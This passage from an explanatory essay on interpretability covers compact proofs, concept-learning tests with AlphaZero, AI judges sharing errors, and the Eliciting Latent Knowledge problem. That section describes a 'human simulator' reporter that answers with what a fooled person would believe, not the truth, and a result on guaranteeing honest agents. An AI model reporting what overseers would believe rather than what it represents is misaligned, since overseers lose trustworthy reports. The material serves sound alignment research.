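The more a proof relies on understanding the network, the shorter it can be, but its guarantee is weaker if that understanding is only approximately right. Gross and colleagues found that sub-cubic proofs gave stronger guarantees for networks whose attention fitted the simple account more closely, even when the proofs were the same length.

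Compact proofs are appealing for concepts that no human holds because a computer checks the proof, so nobody has to recognize the concept or find the explanation plausible. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), a companion to Ayonrinde and Jaburi's paper, recommends compact proofs for grading any causal explanation of a network, however researchers arrived at it.

The main difficulty is noise. If a network makes 100 independent errors of about 0.01, they mostly cancel, and the total is usually around 0.1. Without information about how the errors combine, a proof must allow for the worst case, a total of 1. When Gross and colleagues simplified each of the network's matrices separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, so the guarantee was useless. They suspect there is often no short, human-readable reason why such errors don't add up. A weak guarantee could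 therefore mean that the explanation misses an important concept, or only that it can't account for harmless noise.

So far the method has been shown on one-layer networks doing a toy task, and Gross and colleagues say the proofs gave them no qualitatively new insights. A short proof also isn't necessarily understandable. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that a zip file is shorter than the original but doesn't obviously help anyone understand it. A compact proof based on D would show that D explains a lot of the network's behaviour, even if nobody knew what D meant.

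### Learners who copy and judges who share the mistake

A learner can pass a test by copying, as the grandmasters may have done by imitating AlphaZero's quiet moves. To detect this, the final test should include positions that look similar but where the concept calls for a different move. In the puzzle where AlphaZero provokes a pawn move to h6, a researcher could alter the position so that a pawn on h6 no longer weakens Black's king. A player who has learned the concept, rather than copied the move, should then stop playing the bishop move that provokes h6.

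Scoring can also underestimate what players learned. Schut and colleagues noticed that in the final phase, players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments but chose another one and were marked wrong. Some of these players may have learned the concept without trusting it enough to use it.

An AI judge may make the same mistakes as the system that wrote the explanation, just as the word "lack" shortened Gemini's answers as well as Gemma's. A judge from another developer helps a little, but models trained on similar text can share associations. It is safer to rely on outcomes that no judge decides, such as measured activations, the results of games, or a laboratory measurement of whether a protein still folds. Where an AI judge is unavoidable, researchers can include descriptions they know are wrong and count how many it accepts.

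A more basic objection is that, by Freiesleben's definition, successfully teaching a concept to people makes it human. The learning test can still show that people lacked the concept before and can have it now, but it can never confirm a concept that is permanently beyond people. Nobody could learn such a concept or use a description of it, so researchers could establish only its structure and how the network uses it.

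D's structure and use are still worth establishing. If D reliably makes a model send data where it shouldn't, engineers can monitor and suppress D without knowing what it means. But they can't predict which new situations will activate it.

### Reporting what people would believe

Some explanations come from a translator, a system that puts a network's internal states into words, such as the verbalizer in a natural language autoencoder. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains how a translator could pass every check that people can make and still be wrong.

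"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. Its *predictor* takes camera footage and a planned series of actions and predicts what the camera will show next. Some plans would replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, and the predicted footage would look fine. To predict that footage correctly, the predictor must represent the tampering somewhere. The engineers add a *reporter*, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" They train it on simple cases where people are sure of the answer.

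This training could produce two different reporters. A *direct translator* works out the answer from what the predictor represents. A *human simulator* answers with what a person watching the footage would believe. The two disagree only when the footage would fool a person. If the training answers are all correct and none of the footage would fool a person, both reporters get every training question right. If some of the answers are wrong because a person was fooled, training favours the human simulator, since it reproduces the mistakes.

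The verbalizer in Anthropic's natural language autoencoder began by imitating another model's guesses, which were based only on the text. If it kept doing this, it would describe the text sensibly but leave out anything the network represents that a reader wouldn't expect. Training it to reconstruct the activation discourages this only to the extent that the omissions lower the reconstruction score.

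Even a direct translator must map the network's variables onto human ones, which is the *ontology problem*. If the predictor represents what is at each point in space, the mapping is easy, because the reporter can search the points for the diamond and report "in the vault" or "in a robber's bag". But the predictor might use variables that have no simple relation to objects like diamonds and robbers. *ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center's announcement of the work, describes learning this mapping as the core difficulty.

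Christiano and colleagues consider several ways to get better training answers, and find a possible failure for each:

- The person who planned the tampering could supply the answers. But the reporter could then learn to simulate a person who thinks of every trick that people know, and still miss tricks based on physics that nobody understands.
- AI assistants could teach people more science first. But training a network may be a cheaper way to acquire some knowledge than any process that people can follow, so the predictor could stay ahead.
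- People could adopt the model of the world that predicts best. But that model might contain nothing that corresponds to "diamond", and people would no longer know how to answer the question.

They want a procedure for recognizing the right correspondence in any model. They don't have one, but they don't conclude that the problem is hopeless. People who could inspect the predictor's model in detail might find the right correspondence obvious once they saw it, and recognizing it might take them much less time than building the model themselves.

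A more recent result suggests that mismatched concepts are only part of the difficulty. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) assumes that the developers and the AI agree on which variables the world contains, which removes the ontology problem. It proves that, even if every evaluation during training is correct, a training strategy can't guarantee an honest agent unless it favours some robustly capable agents over others. The proof doesn't rule out strategies that favour some agents, such as the methods Christiano and colleagues discuss for steering training towards the direct translator. It also allows for a strategy that produces an honest agent most of the time without guaranteeing one.

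The tests of structure and use avoid this problem because they don't need a translator. The test of description is most informative in cases that would fool a person. Researchers can construct such cases by planting a mechanism in a network, for example by training a model on a rule that differs from the one its text suggests. If the translator reports the suggested rule, it is describing what a reader would believe. Outside such experiments, researchers may not know which cases would fool them.

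### Four cases compared

The table applies the four tests to examples from earlier sections. The language-model feature represents any feature that experts classed as "noisy activation" in the Gemma autoencoder, and the protein feature is the one active in the Nudix box.

| Case | Structure | Use | Description | Learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero's idea behind the bishop move | Partly: fits new positions, but in one network | Not shown: the steering tests used known themes | Weak: a loose summary in words | Yes for machine students; unclear for the grandmaster (0 of 4, then 2 of 4, no control) |
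| Waves in modular addition | Yes, though some training settings give other mechanisms | Yes: accuracy falls to chance without them | Yes: a formula explains 95% of the variance in scores | Not tested, but school trigonometry is enough |
| Unlabelled Gemma feature | Unknown | Unknown | None | Not possible yet |
| Protein feature for the Nudix box | Partly: recurs across proteins, but in one model | Not shown for this feature | Good: it led to a missing annotation | Not needed: biologists had the concept |

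The waves have the best record and are also the easiest to describe. Before anyone thought to view them as waves, they would have resembled the Gemma features, with a list of top inputs that made no sense. Tests of structure and use would still have shown that they were worth further study.

The strongest candidate for a machine-only concept would pass both of those tests while every attempt to describe it failed. None of the four cases has this pattern. Attempts to describe the Gemma features failed, but the experts sorted them by reading passages, labels and scores, which doesn't show whether the network uses them. Researchers could compare each of the roughly 7,000 such features in that autoencoder with random directions of the same size and look for counterparts in a second autoencoder, without knowing what any of them means. Most would probably turn out to be noise, and researchers could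 then try to describe or teach the few that passed.
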